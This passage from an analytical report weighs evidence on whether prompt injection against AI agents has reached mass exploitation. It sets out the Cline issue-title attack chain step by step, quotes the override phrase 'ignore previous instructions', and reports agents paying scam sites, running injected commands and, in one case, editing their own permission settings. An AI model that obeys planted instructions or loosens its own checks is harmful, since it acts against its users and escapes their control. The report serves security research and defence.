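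No wave of such attacks on cars has followed. Attackers earn nothing by making a car misread a road sign, and a vandal who wants to cause a crash can simply remove the sign. People do try to get past image classifiers, for example when they want a filter to let through a banned picture or a fake login page. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, 2023) examined fake login pages that had got past a company's image-based detector and found simple tricks, such as blurred or cropped logos, that need no knowledge of the network. The calculated changes of 2013 take more work than these tricks and earn attackers no more.

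Adversarial examples are the closest of these weaknesses to prompt injection. In both cases an attacker gives a model input designed to mislead it, and neither has a complete fix. But a misled classifier usually produces only a wrong label, while a misled agent may send a file or make a payment. The lack of large-scale attacks on classifiers is therefore only weak evidence that criminals will leave agents alone.

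### Correcting the average

These are censored cases, meaning that exploitation at scale has not happened by the end of observation and only a minimum lag is known.

| Weakness | First public demonstration | Minimum lag by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | nearly 13 years |
| Rowhammer | June 2014 | about 12½ years |
| Spectre and Meltdown | January 2018 | nearly 9 years |

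The four exploited classes have an average lag of about five years, if we count Carna for default passwords and use the longest estimate for macros. Including the three unexploited classes at their minimum lags raises the average to nearly eight years. Even that is too low, because it assumes mass attacks on all three begin today. A proper estimate needs a method designed for censored cases.

This report includes the new cases because they were never exploited at scale, so its count of three unexploited classes out of seven can't be used to estimate how often known weaknesses escape mass exploitation. Famous weaknesses are also a poor sample of unexploited ones, because most weaknesses that nobody exploits never become famous.

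### Attacks have to pay on average

Florêncio and Herley, both at Microsoft Research, ask in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) why most internet users come to no harm each year, although many of them ignore basic security advice. Their answer is that a criminal who attacks a crowd has to pay for the whole crowd. In slightly simplified form, an attack on *n* users is profitable only if

(1 − *p*) × (*s*₁*G*₁ + *s*₂*G*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*G*ₙ) > *C*

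Here *p* is the probability that a bank or other service stops the fraud, *s* is the probability that a particular user falls victim, *G* is what the attacker would gain from that user, and *C* is the cost of attacking all users. A few very easy victims don't make the attack worthwhile, because the attacker doesn't know in advance who they are.

"Where Do All the Attacks Go?" uses as its main example a bank password that is the name of the user's dog. Suppose that 1 per cent of users choose such a password, and that a program can find the dog's name online for 1 per cent of users and the bank username for 1 per cent. If these are independent, the attack opens one account in a million. Because the attack is so simple, perhaps a hundred criminals try it, and they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money. If each account holds $100, a criminal can expect a ten-thousandth of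 a cent per person attacked, which is less than it costs to find out the name of one person's dog.

The attack in this example succeeds too rarely and attracts too many competitors. Other attacks fail because the average victim is worth too little, because the bank catches most of the fraud, or because criminals have cheaper options. Criminals probably neglect Rowhammer and Spectre mainly because they have cheaper options, and stickers on road signs mainly because each victim is worth too little.

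Herley (2016) adds in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that few kinds of attack can grow cheaply. In a scalable attack, doubling the number of people attacked barely raises the cost. Spam and self-spreading viruses meet this condition, but any attack that needs work on each victim does not. A criminal who can't attack everyone has to pick targets, which is hard when good ones are rare. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one success in twenty attempts, the criminal must find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else.

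Attackers also have to turn access into money. Herley cites a market where hijacked computers sold for $100 to $180 per thousand, or at most 18 cents each. At that price, it wouldn't be worth spending a day hammering the memory of one ordinary computer.

This theory is persuasive but easy to apply after the fact, since anyone can say that an attack never came because it was unprofitable. It also covers only attackers who want money. The Samy worm and the Concept virus both exploited weaknesses at scale without earning their creators anything, as far as anyone knows.

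Whether an attack is worth the effort can also change, as it did for two of the examples Florêncio and Herley gave in 2011. One was a way to use a stolen European bank card without knowing its PIN. They thought criminals had no need for it, because criminals could use American cards, which had no such protection. Houda Ferradi and colleagues, in *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (2015), examined cards from a gang that had begun using the method by 2011. The gang made about 7,000 purchases, worth nearly €600,000, with 40 altered cards. The other example was taking over a banking session while the user is logged in, which is more work than stealing a password that can be used at any time. Passwords alone later became less useful as more services asked for a second proof of identity. In July 2022 Microsoft reported that one phishing campaign had tried to steal logged-in sessions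 at more than 10,000 organisations in under a year.

### Why attackers keep using old exploits

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2022), by Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams, extends the economic argument. Writing and testing a new exploit takes a lot of work, while reusing an existing one takes almost none. An attacker should therefore keep using an old exploit until patches have made it ineffective on too many machines. The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. The paper finds all three patterns in a large set of recorded attacks.

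Newer data show the same preference for old bugs. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* (2024) analysed 8.6 million daily observations of exploitation. About 38 per cent involved bugs published more than ten years earlier, and only 6 per cent involved bugs less than a year old. Some of the old activity probably comes from infected machines that keep scanning with no one controlling them. This also requires no money or effort from criminals, so it fits the model, but it isn't evidence that they chose to target old bugs.

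As long as these old methods bring in enough money, criminals have little reason to switch to a new class of weakness, even one with a working demonstration.

### The share of vulnerabilities ever exploited

The best figures on how many weaknesses attackers use come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a given bug in the next thirty days. Cyentia's study used the data behind it. By the end of May 2024, CVE, the public register of individual bugs, had 237,687 entries, and the organisations that supply data to EPSS had seen exploitation of 13,807 of them, or 5.8 per cent. The share had stayed near 6 per cent for several years.

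Stricter or more recent counts give lower figures:

| Source | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyentia, 2024 | Bugs ever seen exploited, out of all published | 5.8% |
| Root Evidence, 2026 | Bugs with confirmed exploitation, out of those published since 2018 | 1.5% |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | Bugs newly known to be exploited, relative to bugs published in the same period | 1.4% |

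The second row comes from a security company's press release on 01net, *Root Evidence Finds the “Vulnpocalypse” Isn’t Showing Up in the Data*. It leaves out older bugs, which attackers have had longer to exploit. The third row, from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, divides the number of newly exploited bugs by the number of newly published ones. It is not the share of bugs ever exploited, because many of the 495 newly exploited bugs were published in earlier years. The ratio was 2.7 per cent in late 2023 and has fallen mainly because people are publishing bugs much faster. In the first half of 2026, publications rose by 45 per cent compared with the previous six months, while newly exploited bugs rose by 10 per cent.

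The best estimate is therefore that about 6 per cent of known bugs are ever exploited, though the current figure is probably somewhat lower. The latest version of EPSS covers more than 318,000 bugs, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, which is a third more than Cyentia's study covered. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) predicts that the share will keep falling as people find more bugs that nobody bothers to exploit. VulnCheck is more cautious because evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after the bug does.

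Widespread exploitation is much rarer. In Cyentia's data from more than 100,000 organisations, half of the exploited bugs were never targeted at more than 0.02 per cent of them. Only 9.1 per cent of exploited bugs, or about one in 190 of all published bugs, were targeted at more than 1 per cent of organisations. These figures include failed attempts, so the share that compromised a thousand or more organisations is probably smaller.

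None of these percentages can be used as the probability that criminals will exploit a whole class of weakness, because a class such as SQL injection contains thousands of bugs and attackers need only some of them to be useful. In Cyentia's data, 70 per cent of the exploited bugs had their first known attack within a year of publication, so a single bug that has gone unexploited for several years will probably stay unexploited. But SQL injection, as a class, went nine years before its first mass attack.

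### Exploitation that nobody detects

All these figures include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they miss any that left no trace. Detection systems mostly find the attacks their makers designed them to recognise, and *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) criticises EPSS for favouring bugs that such systems commonly detect. Any single observer also sees only a small part of the exploitation. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as decoys, and they recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 bugs it listed as newly exploited.

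The objection is particularly strong for the three unexploited classes. The discoverers of Spectre and Meltdown warned that an attack would leave no trace in a computer's ordinary logs. A bit flipped by Rowhammer looks like a hardware fault, and a misread image looks like an ordinary classifier error. An intelligence agency could have used Spectre against a few people for years without anyone finding out. We should therefore have little confidence that nobody has ever used these weaknesses.

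Exploitation at scale is much harder to hide. As Herley points out, an attack that reaches millions of people alerts both defenders and rival criminals. Thieves also have to spend or move what they steal, which can expose the theft. After the CardSystems theft, for example, banks found purchases made with counterfeit cards. Such losses show that a crime occurred but not always how, and a bank whose customers lost money through Spectre might well blame phishing. But a mass attack would stay hidden this way only if investigators made the same mistake in thousands of cases and no one involved talked or left the attack code where a researcher would find it.

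## Hidden instructions for AI agents on public web pages

An instruction meant for other people's AI agents has to be placed where those agents will read it, often on a public web page. Researchers can search billions of these pages and have found thousands of planted instructions. Most come from website owners who want to confuse or turn away the programs that collect text for AI companies. A few are meant to get money or secrets, but researchers have not identified any agent in these searches that handed anything over.

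### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, regularly publishes archives of billions of web pages. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the archive for October 2025, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. (A host is a named web server, such as the one behind a company's shop or blog.) They worked in three steps:

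1. They collected phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", from research papers and reports of attacks. Swapping in synonyms brought the list to 3,963 phrases.
2. A program searched for all these phrases at once and found 27,860 matches. It covered the pages and also their headers, lines of technical information that a server sends with each page and that browsers don't display.
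3. Two reviewers sorted the matches into groups of similar cases and removed those that only quoted or explained such a phrase, for instance in a tutorial.

Removing the false matches left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million. Fewer than half of the matches were genuine, so an automatic count of suspicious phrases would have more than doubled the total.

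The researchers found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, for a total of 15,387 on 2,042 hosts. They searched these engines only for pages with matching phrases, so the extra cases show what people plant but not how common such instructions are. The number of hosts is also misleading, because one hosting company or one piece of software may well have put the same text on about half of them. The same request to repeat a fixed text forever appeared on 1,018 hosts, and an instruction in a header named X-LLM appeared on 1,017, almost certainly the same hosts.

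Most of the instructions are copies. The researchers sorted them into 363 wordings, 54 of which accounted for 95 per cent of the instructions. The most common wording, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

Many of the planted instructions are also old. The Internet Archive had year-old copies of about 8,600 of the pages from the crawl, and 66 per cent of those copies already contained a planted instruction. This is more consistent with notices that site owners put up and forgot than with a criminal campaign.

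### Who planted them and why

Site operators planted 80.6 per cent of the instructions in the crawl. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that other people had supplied to a site, such as job advertisements, and 1.8 per cent were in user contributions such as comments. In the SQL injection attacks of 2008, by contrast, attackers had broken into every altered website.

An outsider could put an instruction in a comment on a popular site to reach its visitors, as in stored cross-site scripting. The search found only 220 instructions of this kind, on 81 hosts. But criminals can also set up their own websites, so an instruction from a site's operator may also be harmful.

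Khodayari and colleagues also labelled all 15,387 instructions by aim. Some have more than one aim, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it reusing personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override its instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
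| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets | 13 | 10 |

Much of the disruption looks like self-defence, although the researchers class it as offensive. There were only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 of them must have had instructions from both of the first two rows. An owner who forbids AI companies to use a page and then asks their models for random numbers is probably trying to make the page useless to them.

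Instructions that could do serious damage are rare. The first row includes 157 instructions to run commands, for example to delete files or a database. Together with the 13 instructions to reveal secrets, they make up at most 1.1 per cent of the total. The classification has no category for instructions to make payments, although security companies have found some on web pages.

### How often models obeyed

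To test whether such instructions work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different ones at random and asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each one. They gave every model each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials, and checked all the answers by hand.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, without formatting | 3.9% | 0.7% |
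| Source code of the page | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured outline of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The smallest models followed the hidden instructions most often, in 8 per cent of their plain-text trials, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 per cent for the other groups of models. Plain text is riskier than source code because it lacks the formatting that the page's owner used to hide a passage from human readers, so the passage looks like any other. The source code still shows that the passage is in invisible type.

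Some of the figures are low partly because models failed when the page was too long for them, but this explains little of the difference. Leaving out the failed trials would raise the rate for source code from 1.1 to only about 1.4 per cent. In six trials, the model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

These rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. The models had no tools, so the worst outcome was a bad summary. The planted texts were mostly pranks and notices that nobody had refined against a particular model. Attacks designed to succeed do so more often. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in the user's browser. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without special protections and 11.2 per cent with them.

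One small test suggests that a careless user request can undo much of a model's caution. Andrews, who works for Signals Corps, a company that sells protection for agents, tested three Claude models with instructions in headers. None of them acted on the instructions by default. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in 7 of 9 runs, though nine runs are too few for a reliable rate.

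### Google's scan of the same archive

In April 2026 Google published a similar search, also of Common Crawl. Its researchers looked for well-known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found much the same mix of pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. Some site owners also left helpful notes asking AI systems to add context to their summaries.

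The few attempts at theft or destruction were crude, and most seemed to be pranks or experiments by individual site owners. In 2025, researchers published more advanced methods of stealing data, but Google saw no significant use of them and concluded that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale".

Google found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year. But Google gave no absolute figures, and a rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32 per cent. The archives also vary in size between two and three billion pages, so a larger February archive could account for part of the increase if Google didn't correct for size.

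Google expects both the number and the quality of attacks to grow soon. More capable agents are worth more to an attacker, and attackers can use AI to do some of their work more cheaply. In Florêncio and Herley's terms, the gain per victim would rise and the cost of the attack would fall. The forecast is reasonable, but three months of growth from an unknown starting point add little support to it.

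The two searches also confirm each other less than they seem to, because both used the same archive and similar search phrases and so would have missed the same things.

### What security companies have found

Security companies have found clearer signs of crime in data from their own products and scans than the researchers found in Common Crawl. But these companies sell defences against such attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

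In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described thirteen cases of web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. The most elaborate was a scam advertisement for military glasses, whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad-checking system to approve it. Instructions on other pages were to make a donation, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 concludes that criminals are using the technique, but it knows of no case in which it worked on an ad-checking system and reports no victims of the other pages.

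Destructive commands made up 14.2 per cent of the aims that Unit 42 recorded, and unauthorised payments 6.2 per cent. Both shares are much larger than the search by Khodayari and colleagues would suggest. But Unit 42 gives no totals, so the percentages could describe a few dozen pages or many thousands. Unit 42 also probably examines more suspicious sites than a general crawl does, because it looks for threats to customers.

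Another company, Forcepoint, searched for four common phrases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten of the live sites the company found. Two ask for money, and one asks for an API key, a kind of password that programs use. The one asking for a key may be a hacking-contest puzzle, because it also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in such contests. Sewani treats all ten as attacks, including a hidden note that tells the AI to write a poem about corn instead of discussing the page. He also takes the similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools, but people copying one another's jokes would produce the same pattern.

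The best evidence of criminal intent comes from Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026. It describes a website that poses as software documentation and contains hidden text telling agents they must buy a $3 licence to continue their task. The site's operator pushed it up the search results and has ten projects on the code-sharing platform GitHub that link to similar sites. A second scam site imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructs AI systems to rank the fake address first.

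Zscaler tested an agent on the first site with 26 models, using no real money and setting no spending limit. Four of the models paid. On the second site, two of the 26 classified the fake DeBank site as genuine, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real DeBank page.

It is unknown whether any agent has paid outside the test. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet has received payments, but they were larger than the site's $3 price, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier scams. Human visitors can also see the offer, so even a $3 payment might come from a person. At that price, a thousand deceived agents would bring in only $3,000.

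One site appears in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's reports, and another appears in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's, so adding up the companies' cases would count both twice. If the companies found these sites independently, the overlap also suggests that there were few openly criminal sites to find.

### Counts from the second half of 2026

Newer counts don't show a sharp rise, though none repeats the method of Khodayari and colleagues. Andrews searched the headers of 217 million pages, a tenth of Common Crawl's archive for September 2026. Addressing AI systems in headers has become routine, and 7,959 sites did it, nearly all to point them to another file or service. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, 22 of which were pranks. The search of the October 2025 archive found instructions from site operators on 179 hosts, but it was more than five times as large and covered whole pages, so the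 two results are hard to compare exactly.

Two other searches looked at llms.txt files, in which a website can give AI systems a short guide to its pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* reports prompt injections in only "a few" of 584,107 files. In October, Andrews's company found two attempts among 113,457 sites. Common Crawl also cites a study in which nobody had ever requested 97 per cent of these files, so attackers have little reason to use them.

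*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks, which is one sign of more serious preparation. An automated tool made the SQL injection wave of 2008 possible, but tools under development are still a long way from a mass attack.

### What the searches miss

Nearly all of these searches relied on known phrases, so most would miss an instruction that was reworded, written in another language or put in an image. Someone trying to rob agents has more reason to do this than someone making a joke. The counts are therefore minimums, and they probably leave out a larger share of serious attempts than of pranks.

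A website can also show the instruction only to AI agents and send everyone else a page without it. Some servers already check whether a visitor is an AI bot. In Andrews's scan, 139 sites sent a header recording the result of this check, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as an AI bot. Most of these sites are presumably managing their traffic, but a criminal who can recognise a particular agent can also recognise a researcher's crawler and hide the instruction from it.

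Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, so it contains little from Facebook, LinkedIn or X. Google says people have seen prompt injections on social media and plans a separate study of them.

Email and private documents are a bigger gap, because outside researchers can't search them at all. An attacker can email a chosen victim, and the message goes straight to an assistant that may have access to the whole mailbox, whereas someone who plants text on a web page has to wait for a suitable agent to visit the page. Documents can also carry an instruction to a chosen reader. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a plaintiff without a lawyer had hidden prompt injections in US court filings and hid more after the first were discovered. A web crawl would probably miss a case like this.

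### From a planted instruction to a victim

For a planted instruction to work, an agent has to open the page, and its software has to pass the instruction to the model. Some software drops the headers, which contained more than half of the operators' instructions in the October 2025 crawl. The model then has to follow the instruction, and the agent needs permission to carry it out. A payment also has to get past any spending limit and the bank's checks.

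A rough calculation from Khodayari and colleagues' figures suggests that an agent reading random web pages in plain text would follow one harmful instruction in roughly 300 million pages. About 8 pages in a million contain an instruction, and the model obeys about 3.9 per cent of the time. At most about 1.1 per cent of the instructions are to run a command or reveal a secret, and the calculation assumes that models obey these as readily as the others. The agent might still lack the permission to carry out the harmful instruction.

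Agents don't read pages at random, however. The operator of the $3 licence scam had pushed its page up the search results for one software library. An agent looking for that library would be quite likely to open the page, however rare such pages are on the web. A few well-placed pages like this could reach many agents without visibly changing the counts.

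## Recorded compromises of AI agents and what the records miss

Searches of the web find planted instructions, but not the people they harm. Incident records do include victims, though many of the cases filed as attacks on AI agents have nothing to do with planted text. They fall into three groups:

- An agent obeyed planted instructions and somebody suffered for it.
- Attackers got into an agent's software through an ordinary bug or a malicious package, without having to mislead a model.
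- Researchers showed that an attack works, with no real victims.

Only the first kind shows criminals exploiting agents' tendency to obey what they read. The best-documented case, an attack on the coding tool Cline, used planted text to take over a single agent. An attack involving an AI agent reached thousands of victims in spring 2026, but it relied on a missing check in the code around the agent.

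### The Cline attack

Cline is an open-source coding agent that, according to its developers, has been installed 5 million times. On 21 December 2025, they set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort the problem reports ("issues") posted on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The software copied each issue's title directly into the prompt of the second agent, which could run commands.

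Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how an issue title could give an outsider control of Cline's releases:

1. The title tells the agent to install a helper tool before it goes on.
2. The agent installs the attacker's package, which immediately runs a program that the model has had no chance to inspect.
3. The program fills the project's cache, a store of files shared by its automated jobs, with more than 10 gigabytes of junk. GitHub deletes the older entries to make room, and the program puts altered files in their place.
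4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes the nightly test version loads the altered files, which send the attacker the tokens (a kind of password) for publishing Cline.

The nightly tokens could also publish the ordinary version. Khan, a security researcher, tried the first two steps on a copy of the project, and the agent installed the package every time. The third step had become much easier a month before Cline added the agent, when GitHub began clearing overfull caches more often than once a day.

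Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting agent about half an hour later, but somebody else had already found the problem. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* gives a timeline taken from a public archive of GitHub activity. It includes an issue with a planted instruction from a user called "glthub-actions", spelled with an L in place of the first I. On 28 January this user closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed in a way typical of Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had written and made public.

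On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working tokens. Cline answered that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong token. On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer. Cline withdrew the version after eight hours. By then it had been downloaded about 4,000 times, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

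Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation of the flaw to eight days after Khan's disclosure, when the malicious release came out. The sorting agent no longer existed by then, so the attacker must have stolen the token earlier. Khan calls the issue title only "the most obvious path", which is more careful than most later accounts. The January issue and the failures that followed it make any other path unlikely.

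The Cline compromise does not count as exploitation at scale. The planted text took over one agent, and developers then downloaded the bad version from npm, the usual public registry for such packages, without anything misleading their own agents. LWN's headline figure of 4,000 machines is probably too high, because build servers and security scanners also download new packages automatically. It is unclear whether the attacker could control the copies of OpenClaw.

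But the case does show how one injection can harm thousands of people indirectly. The attacker had a token that could have delivered any program to Cline's users, but chose a fairly harmless program. The case also marks the milestone of first malicious use, at least for attacks with known victims, about three years after Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect injection in February 2023.

### Criminal tools and instruction files

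No known mass attack has used the criminal tools for indirect prompt injection that Underhill reported in August 2026. The Cline attacker may not have needed a criminal's tool, because Cacheract was free to download and another company had already published the kind of configuration mistake that Cline made. Security researchers publish such tools so developers can test their own systems, but they also save attackers weeks of work.

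Attackers have also started planting text in AGENTS.md, a file that many coding agents read when they begin work on a project. Developers use it to explain, for example, how to run the tests. It works better for attackers than a web page because agents are supposed to follow it. A malicious version doesn't have to get the model to treat data as a command, and it can look like ordinary project advice. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, reported an attack of this kind on 26 October.

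According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), the security company Check Point has seen attackers plant configuration files that agents reload in each session, so one successful attack also affects later sessions. Such a file in a popular project could reach everyone who copies the project and opens it with an agent, so it could more plausibly reach thousands of victims than a hidden instruction on a random web page. Neither account establishes how many people this method has harmed.

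### Meta's account recovery agent

In the largest known attack involving an AI agent, the attackers made their requests openly in a chat, without hidden text. Meta had introduced a support agent to help Instagram users who had lost access to their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the attack that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. In the video, the attacker connected from an internet address near the account owner's home town, asked for a password reset and chose to chat with the agent. The attacker then told the agent to link the account to a new email address. The agent sent a code to that address, which was enough to set a new password.

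At the end of May, attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of a senior member of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short account names that could resell for more than half a million dollars.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the incident to "a bug in a separate code path". The system failed to check that the email address belonged to the account. Meta maintains that the support agent itself worked as intended. Accounts that required a second proof of identity at login were safe.

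The Decoder, citing Meta's filing in Maine, reports that attackers compromised "at least 20,225 accounts" in nearly seven weeks. "At least" is probably a mistake. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta calls its figure for that state an upper bound, because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners, and Meta presumably counted the same way everywhere. Even if the real owners made half of the resets, attackers used one method to take over the accounts of about 10,000 unrelated people in under two months, which is exploitation at scale.

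It is harder to decide whether the incident was an attack on the model. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compares it to tricking human support staff. A careful employee might well have asked for proof of identity. On that view, the agent's willingness to help was part of the weakness, and direct prompt injection reached scale about three and a half years after September 2022.

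Meta's explanation fits the evidence better. In the video, the attacker makes a plain request and does not have to persuade the agent to break any rule. An ordinary web form with the same check missing would have given the same result. The repair Meta promised before relaunching the tool was also to the check, not the model. But the case supports David C's rule that an attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow, since the agent could start a password reset for any account and nothing behind it checked who was asking.

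### LiteLLM and other compromised agent software

LiteLLM, a program included in many tools for building agents, passes an agent's requests to whichever company's model the developer has chosen. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Malware in them collected passwords, keys to cloud services and cryptocurrency wallets.

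FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, based on PyPI's logs. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives the time as about three hours, a figure others have repeated. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, put it at about 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*.

In the first altered version, the malware ran only if a program used one particular part of LiteLLM, but in the second it ran every time Python started. FutureSearch therefore counts the 23,142 downloads of the second version through pip, the standard installer, as infected systems. The number of victims is smaller than the number of downloads. A company that rebuilds its software automatically may have installed the second version dozens of times in those 46 minutes, and a log entry doesn't prove that the installation finished. But the number of victims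 would fall below 2,000 only if they accounted for more than eleven of these downloads each, on average. The LiteLLM compromise probably meets the threshold for scale, although nobody has counted the separate victims.

Dholakia and Jaff trace the attack, which did not require misleading a model, to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically on its own code. LiteLLM had not specified a fixed version of Trivy, so it ran a compromised one that could read the passwords for publishing new releases. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, explain that an attacker had compromised Trivy by abusing one of its automated jobs on GitHub.

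The accounts closest to the event don't support the more dramatic version in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, an article about a report by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The article says that a bot called hackerbot-claw stole LiteLLM's publishing token with no human direction, and that anyone who updated LiteLLM in that period received the bot as well. Dholakia and Jaff do not mention the bot, Snyk names a criminal group called TeamPCP as the attacker, and the malware that FutureSearch analysed was a credential stealer. The bot may have been involved in the earlier break-in at Trivy, since Help Net Security reports that it was attacking badly configured GitHub jobs in February. Even then, it would be an attacker's tool, and LiteLLM's users would still be victims of a malicious package.

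Seven months later, on 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published another version with malware, which stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling the computer remotely. The company had tightened its release process after the March incident and later published an explanation of why that had not been enough.

Other attacks on agent software also relied on familiar methods. One developer published fifteen clean versions of postmark-mcp, a connector that let agents send email, then added one line that passed data to an outsider. Langflow, a program for building agents, had a flaw that let anyone who could reach its server run code there without logging in. The US government's cyber security agency confirmed in May 2025 that attackers were exploiting the flaw.

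### Demonstrations without victims

Researchers have shown far more ways to attack agents with planted text than criminals are known to have used. EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is probably the best-known example. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's files and messages. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot would read the email and send confidential data to the attacker in the address of an image. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that no customers had been affected.

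Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, published a new attack every day in August 2025. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarises the first fifteen, which covered ten products or product families, including ChatGPT, Cursor and Google's Jules. In one attack, planted text got GitHub Copilot to edit its own settings so that it could run commands without asking the user. Willison notes that an alarming number of vendors had not fixed the reported flaws within the usual 90 or 120 days, mostly where a fix would have made the product much less useful.

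The demonstration that came closest to a mass attack dates from June 2026. Many companies use Sentry, a service that collects error messages from their software. The key for sending it messages is public by design, because every visitor's browser needs it. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how Tenet Security sent false errors that looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing a problem. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent read the false one and ran the command in it. The attack worked in 85 per cent of tests on popular agents, even when the prompt told the agent to ignore untrusted data.

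Tenet confirmed the weakness on more than 100 real targets and found 2,388 organisations with usable keys. At an 85 per cent success rate, an attack on all of them would compromise about 2,000, just enough to count as exploitation at scale. That is an upper limit for this list, because some of these organisations surely don't connect an agent to Sentry, and in the others a developer has to ask the agent about errors before somebody deletes the false one. Tenet also has a commercial interest, since it sells protection for agents. Still, one message format worked across many organisations, and an attacker could automate sending it, as the SQL injection tool of 2008 allowed attackers to do with their attacks.

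Some attacks that researchers present as attacks on AI exploit ordinary software flaws. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that any other extension in a user's browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's email. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude's extension started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, without checking that the click was real, and that six lines of code were enough to fake one. The model had no way to distinguish the resulting tasks from ones the user had requested.

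### Which incidents reached scale

| Incident | Way in | Size | At scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, January and February 2026 | Planted text in an issue title, then a stolen token | 1 agent; about 4,000 downloads of the bad version | No |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Malicious package | up to 23,142 infected systems, on FutureSearch's count | Probably |
| Meta, April and May 2026 | Missing check behind a support agent | up to 20,225 accounts | Yes |
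| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Malicious package | not established | Unknown |
| Sentry errors, June 2026 | Planted text in error messages | more than 100 targets, tested by researchers | No |

The incidents that reached scale, or probably did, came from the kinds of weakness that affect all software. No known case in which agents obeyed planted instructions has reached scale. Indirect prompt injection is therefore still a censored case, and its lag is at least three years and nine months as of December 2026.

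### What the records count

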